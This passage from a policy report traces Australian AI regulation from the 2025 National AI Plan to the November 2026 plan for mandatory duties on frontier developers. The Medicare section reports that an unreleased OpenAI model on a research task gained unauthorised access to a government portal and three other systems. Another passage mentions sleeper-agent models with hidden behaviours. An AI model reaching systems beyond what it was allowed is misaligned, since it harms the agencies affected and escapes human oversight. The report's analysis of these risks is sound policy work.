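Ministers were less clear about the institute's authority. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton promised it the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which sounds like enforcement. Cyber Daily reported in *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute* that the Australian Council of Trade Unions welcomed the commitment as a way to hold developers accountable. A week later, in *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, ABC 7.30*, Ferguson asked Ayres twice whether the institute would have its own powers. He eventually answered that "right now it's going to advise",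 and that it was the job of departments and regulators to act.

The institute could study a model and warn a regulator about it, but ministers announced no power for it to demand access to an unreleased model or delay a release. It would depend on developers' cooperation for access, and on another body having the legal power to act on its warnings. Such a body exists for dangerous medical products, but the stress test had just identified the lack of one for general-purpose models as the main gap.

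### The National AI Plan

The government released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) on 2 December. Its goals are to capture the opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. Ministers committed to attracting data centres, supporting Australian AI companies and training workers, and addressed safety in the last three of the plan's nine actions.

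The safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, does not mention the 2024 guardrails. It commits the government to keeping established laws as "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, with each agency and regulator responsible for harms in its own field. Regulators would report gaps in the law to the safety institute, and the government would update laws or introduce targeted new ones as needed. The government also said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. The law firm MinterEllison concluded in *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that there would be no standalone AI Act and that the guardrails would not become mandatory.

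The chapter also lists work under way on consumer law, copyright, health care, medical software and privacy. None of this work covers what developers of general-purpose models should have to do before releasing them. On the more extreme risks, the government mentioned artificial general intelligence as a matter for its national security agencies and promised to consider how its crisis framework would handle AI incidents. Good Ancestors had asked for this kind of planning in 2024.

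On the day of the release, Ferguson told Ayres that the government used to think a tougher law was safer. Ayres replied that the government had worked its way through a process, that the technology was changing, and that it was watching other countries. He gave a fuller defence in *Interview with Kieran Gilbert, Sky News*, where he denied that the fear of scaring off investment was the main reason. He argued that one giant law would make it less clear which regulator was accountable for what, and that a financial regulator that already deals with scams should keep doing so when scammers use AI. Charlton had given another reason at the launch of the institute, saying that any rules written now would be out of date within six or twelve months. Ayres did not rule out further regulation, and in 2026 the government returned to mandatory duties for frontier developers.

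The strongest case for the government's approach is that Australia had little technical ability to examine frontier models in 2025, and a legislature that does not understand a technology can easily regulate the wrong thing. On this view, the government should build expertise first, let existing regulators handle the harms they know, and legislate once the institute can say what is missing. In Science Media Centre's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025), Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, welcomed the gap-by-gap approach as a way to avoid both gaps and overlaps. Javaan Chahl, an engineer at the University of South Australia, doubted that anyone could define AI precisely enough for a court without also covering ordinary software.

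Ayres's argument about accountability is convincing for scams and medical devices, where an accountable regulator exists, but much weaker for general-purpose models, where no existing accountability could be blurred by a new law. Charlton's argument is a good reason not to write a computing threshold or a particular test into an Act. It is a weaker reason not to impose a duty to assess a model's risks and report the results, because that duty would still make sense after the models had changed. The white paper had also proposed to leave the definition of high-risk AI to regulations so that it could be updated. The sequence also risks delay, because if the institute found a serious gap, Parliament would then have to start on a law that the department had already outlined in 2024.

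Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, objected in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* that existing laws were still difficult to apply to AI, a problem the government itself had identified years earlier. In *Tim Ayres’ early Christmas present for the unions*, Alex Hawke, an Opposition frontbencher, said the Treasurer had promised a dedicated review of regulatory gaps after the August roundtable and that the Plan did not contain one.

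The Productivity Commission released its final report on 19 December, after the government had chosen to rely on existing law. The Commission approved of the Plan's commitment to that approach, and cited the government's "previous proposal" for guardrails as an example of regulation to keep as a last resort. But it also told the government to finish and publish the reviews of gaps in existing law as soon as possible, and to start "immediately" on any that had not begun. The government had therefore made its choice before it finished checking where existing law fell short.

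## The 2026 turn to mandatory duties for frontier developers

In early 2026 the government was still relying on existing law to deal with AI risks and was preparing to strengthen part of it. The Department of Home Affairs was consulting on wider powers for ministers to give directions under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which covers services such as energy, water and communications. On 30 April Good Ancestors told the department that it supported the changes, but that the government lacked the information it would need to use the wider powers against AI risks.

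### The charity's case for disclosure

Good Ancestors cared most about two of the proposed changes. One would let a minister act without a formal adverse security assessment, and would relax the rule that other regulatory options must come first. The other would let the minister restrict a high-risk vendor, product or service across a whole sector. The charity thought this power suited AI because energy, water, communications and transport systems might all come to use the same model. If someone compromised that model, the damage could spread through all of these systems within hours.

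Before restricting a vendor, the minister would have to conclude that it posed a material risk to national security. Developers hold most of the evidence needed to reach that conclusion. Good Ancestors therefore asked the government to require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and "model scorecards", similar to the scaling policies and model cards it had recommended to Treasury. The charity considered voluntary disclosure unreliable because developers do not test in a standard way and often do not publish the results.

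The charity also argued that disclosure would make outside testing more useful. Manufacturers build telecommunications equipment to established standards, so a buyer can choose a suitable standard and check whether the equipment meets it. AI models have no equivalent standards. If developers had to state what their models could do and how they had tested them, the Australian AI Safety Institute (AISI) would have specific claims to verify.

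The charity also raised the risk of "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviours that appear only under particular conditions. Disclosure would be less useful against this risk, because a developer would not disclose a behaviour it had planted and could not disclose one it didn't know about.

Second, the charity asked for a system to track AI failures, security incidents and near misses affecting critical infrastructure. Reporting could be mandatory for AI companies and voluntary for other businesses and users. Australia already requires notification of serious aircraft incidents and monitors adverse events involving medical devices. The EU and California had introduced reporting duties for AI. Good Ancestors suggested starting with voluntary reports to an existing agency and making reporting mandatory later.

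### The July standards

By July, assistant technology minister Andrew Charlton had indicated that the government was considering new powers and stronger enforcement, according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a bulletin by independent MP Kate Chaney on her website. Charlton distinguished the everyday harms of growing AI use from the risks of frontier models. The government's first announcements that month were mostly about other issues.

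In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese (2026) announced mandatory "Australian Standards for AI" and said the government aimed to bring legislation to Parliament early in 2027. Most of the detail he gave was about data centres and copyright. The next generation of large data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and put at least as much energy into it as they took out. AI companies would not be allowed to train models on Australian books, music, art or news unless the artist controlled the use and the price.

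Albanese also set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the standards. He said the government had so far dealt with AI "issue-by-issue, sector by sector" and now needed the kind of national coordination it had developed for aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s. That was a change from December 2025, when industry minister Tim Ayres had defended leaving each harm to the regulator that knew it best. But Albanese did not want to legislate for every possible risk, which he thought could deter investment in Australia. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) called the speech a significant shift.

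Albanese argued that Australia could set terms because AI companies needed its land, energy and computing power. This is a good answer to the Productivity Commission's view that Australia should be a "regulation-taker", but only for companies that want to build in Australia. A developer that trains its models in Texas and sells access online needs no Australian land. *AI in Australia's interests*, the accompanying release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, described the framework as one for "large data centres and AI training" and left consumer safety to a later announcement.

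That announcement came on 20 July from six ministers. The five priorities that Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, set out were:

- a "digital duty of care" that would make AI companies design for safety and act against potential harm
- a second round of privacy reform
- AI safety in the workplace
- consumer law on matters such as surveillance pricing and purchases by AI agents
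- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies

Henry Fraser, a legal academic at Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the renewed energy. The duty of care came closest to regulating developers, but the ministers presented it as consumer protection and did not mention dangerous capabilities or checks before release. They mentioned frontier systems only to report that the AISI had started testing them. The AISI had also begun working with CSIRO, the national science agency, on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend.

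### The Medicare incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model was unreleased and was carrying out an internet research task, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference*. It also reached three other systems. OpenAI learned of the incident in August but did not tell the government until mid-September, according to Guardian coverage summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese called the privacy harm minor and said there was a clear indication that the model had obtained no personal details. He and three ministers nonetheless called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate.

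The department began a rapid review in September with cyber security officials, the AISI and Services Australia, the affected agency. PM&C asked the reviewers whether existing laws, penalties and information-sharing arrangements could deal with AI-driven cyber incidents. It also wanted the review to inform the AI Standards, linking them to the behaviour of frontier models.

Parliament was holding its own inquiry through a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which it had appointed on 20 August, before the government knew of the incident. On 12 October the committee wrote to Albanese with early advice, which Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) summarised. The committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access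 to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. A senator raised concerns that the government had vetted the letter, as The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. He also described new monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. Kwon's support suggests that the industry would do little to resist a reporting rule, although a company under public criticism has good reason to accept one of the less burdensome remedies.

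On 10 November the government released and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but did not publish the findings. The reviewers asked it only to "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving AI agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review creates no duty by itself. The government made a firmer promise in a separate announcement the same day.

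### Six duties and a new regulator

Albanese announced that the government would legislate safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia and set up a regulator to enforce them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The table lists the six duties reported by the Guardian and relayed by Bot Mutiny, beside their nearest equivalents among the ten guardrails of 2024.

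| Duty announced in November 2026 | Nearest 2024 guardrail | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment | 3. Data governance and security | No stated duty to check or trace data |
| Identify and manage serious risks from their models | 2. Risk management | Covers serious risks only |
| Rapidly notify the government of incidents | 8. Supply-chain transparency | Developers report to government; in 2024, deployers would have reported to developers |
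| Allow independent evaluation of their models | 4. Testing; 10. Conformity assessment | Outsiders get a role; the 2024 paper left open self-assessment |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | 1. Accountability process | Concentrates on safety and security |
| Respond to updated standards and rules as technology changes | None | Companies must keep up with new requirements |

The sixth duty answers Charlton's earlier objection that AI rules would soon be out of date. Parliament could put the general duties in an Act and leave the details to standards that officials revise, although companies would then be less certain what they will have to do in two years.

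White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the new regulator would work with the AISI, which would provide technical expertise. The AISI would then have a regulator to act on its warnings about models, which it lacked in 2025. The regulator could impose "significant" penalties, but the government gave no amounts. None of the six duties makes a model's release depend on the result of an evaluation, so a developer could perhaps comply by giving evaluators access and then releasing the model regardless of what they found. The law would need to specify when evaluators get access and what happens if they find something dangerous.

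White described the duties as the government's response to the Medicare incident. That is only part of the explanation, because Charlton was already talking about new powers two months before OpenAI told the government about the incident. The incident probably had more influence on what the new law would cover. In July the standards had mainly been about electricity, water and copyright, and by November the government had added security, evaluation and reporting. Events abroad may also have contributed. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the announcement came amid growing unease about a string of hacking incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies.

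### Who falls outside the plan

The November plan is much narrower than the 2024 proposal. It covers only frontier companies, which the government defined as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). A university with a policy chatbot or a hobbyist adapting a small model would have no duties under it. This removes most of the objections that submitters raised in 2024 about small firms and low-risk uses.

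It also drops proposed protections unrelated to frontier models. An employer that uses an AI program to reject job applicants would have had to train the people overseeing it, tell applicants about the AI's role and handle their complaints. The November plan includes none of these duties. Some of the July priorities, particularly privacy reform, might help applicants, but the framework for automated decisions covers only federal agencies. Deployers can also cause harm by giving an AI agent too much authority, for example over a company's payments, and a duty on the agent's developer does little to prevent that.

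The definition of a frontier company could also exclude developers whose models are dangerous. The standard of "most technologically advanced" changes over time, and a model can remain dangerous after better ones overtake it. A developer that releases an open-weight model online from abroad, with no Australian office or customers, might not count as operating in Australia.

Regulating the companies that do operate there, rather than their products, has the important advantage that it could also cover their unreleased models. Many of the 2024 duties applied when an organisation released or deployed a system, but the OpenAI model that reached the Medicare portal was not on sale.

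A reporter asked Albanese whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws, and he did not answer directly. The notification duty would have helped only after OpenAI learned of the incident in August, so it might have brought the warning forward by two to six weeks. The earlier delay, from June to August, occurred because OpenAI had not noticed the incident. Preventing such a delay would depend on the security controls and on how closely the law requires developers to monitor their own models.

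### Penalties and criminal liability

AI researcher Toby Walsh doubted that fines would work. He told the Guardian that the companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough", and he wanted the people in charge to be criminally liable. The government has moved towards criminal liability but has not committed to it. The review's eighth recommendation asks the Attorney-General's Department to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, and a separate "failure to prevent" offence. A company could commit this offence if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

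Home affairs minister Tony Burke said the purpose was to stop anyone arguing that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". This sort of offence suits AI because prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted the harm. They would still have to show that the company's precautions were inadequate, which is difficult while experts disagree about what is adequate. A court might look at the developer's published safety framework, but that would make a company that promised very little easier to defend than one that promised a lot, so the regulator's standards would be a better benchmark. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident.

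Criminal liability could also discourage the reporting that the government wants, because a developer may hesitate to tell the authorities about a serious incident if its account could become evidence against it. The reviewers seem to have anticipated this, since their fourth recommendation suggests protections for companies that disclose incidents, similar to existing limits on how agencies use what companies tell them about cyber attacks. The government will have to decide how much protection to give, since companies may stay quiet if they get too little, but too much could let a careless developer escape punishment by reporting promptly.

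Technology journalist Leigh Stark (2026), in *Australian government set to hold big AI responsible*, raised the more basic question of whether anyone could enforce the duties when AI companies were struggling to control their own models. He thought the duties were good ideas, but noted that the government had explained little about how they would work. The difficulty of controlling models is a serious problem for the duty to manage risks, but matters less for notification, since a company that cannot control a model can still report what the model did.

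### Timing and the committee's final report

The government announced a law in November but did not pass one. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expected legislation in early 2027, although the article's headline was "Australia Legislates Six AI Safety Obligations". Reuters reported plans to introduce a bill in 2027, while EconoTimes wrote that the government had set no date. The early-2027 target dates from Albanese's July speech, when the standards were mainly about data centres and copyright. Adding frontier duties and a new regulator to the same bill would give officials much more to draft, and copyright alone could delay the bill.

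*Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* (Dynamic Business, 24 November) covered the joint committee's final report, which made more than 40 recommendations, including one for a safety regulator. The committee also supported training frontier models in Australia, subject to conditions on the companies, and wanted some computing capacity reserved for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Such conditions would give Australia more influence over companies that train models there, but they would not reach developers that train only overseas. For those companies, Australia would have to rely on the new duties and on the developers' wish to keep doing business in the country.
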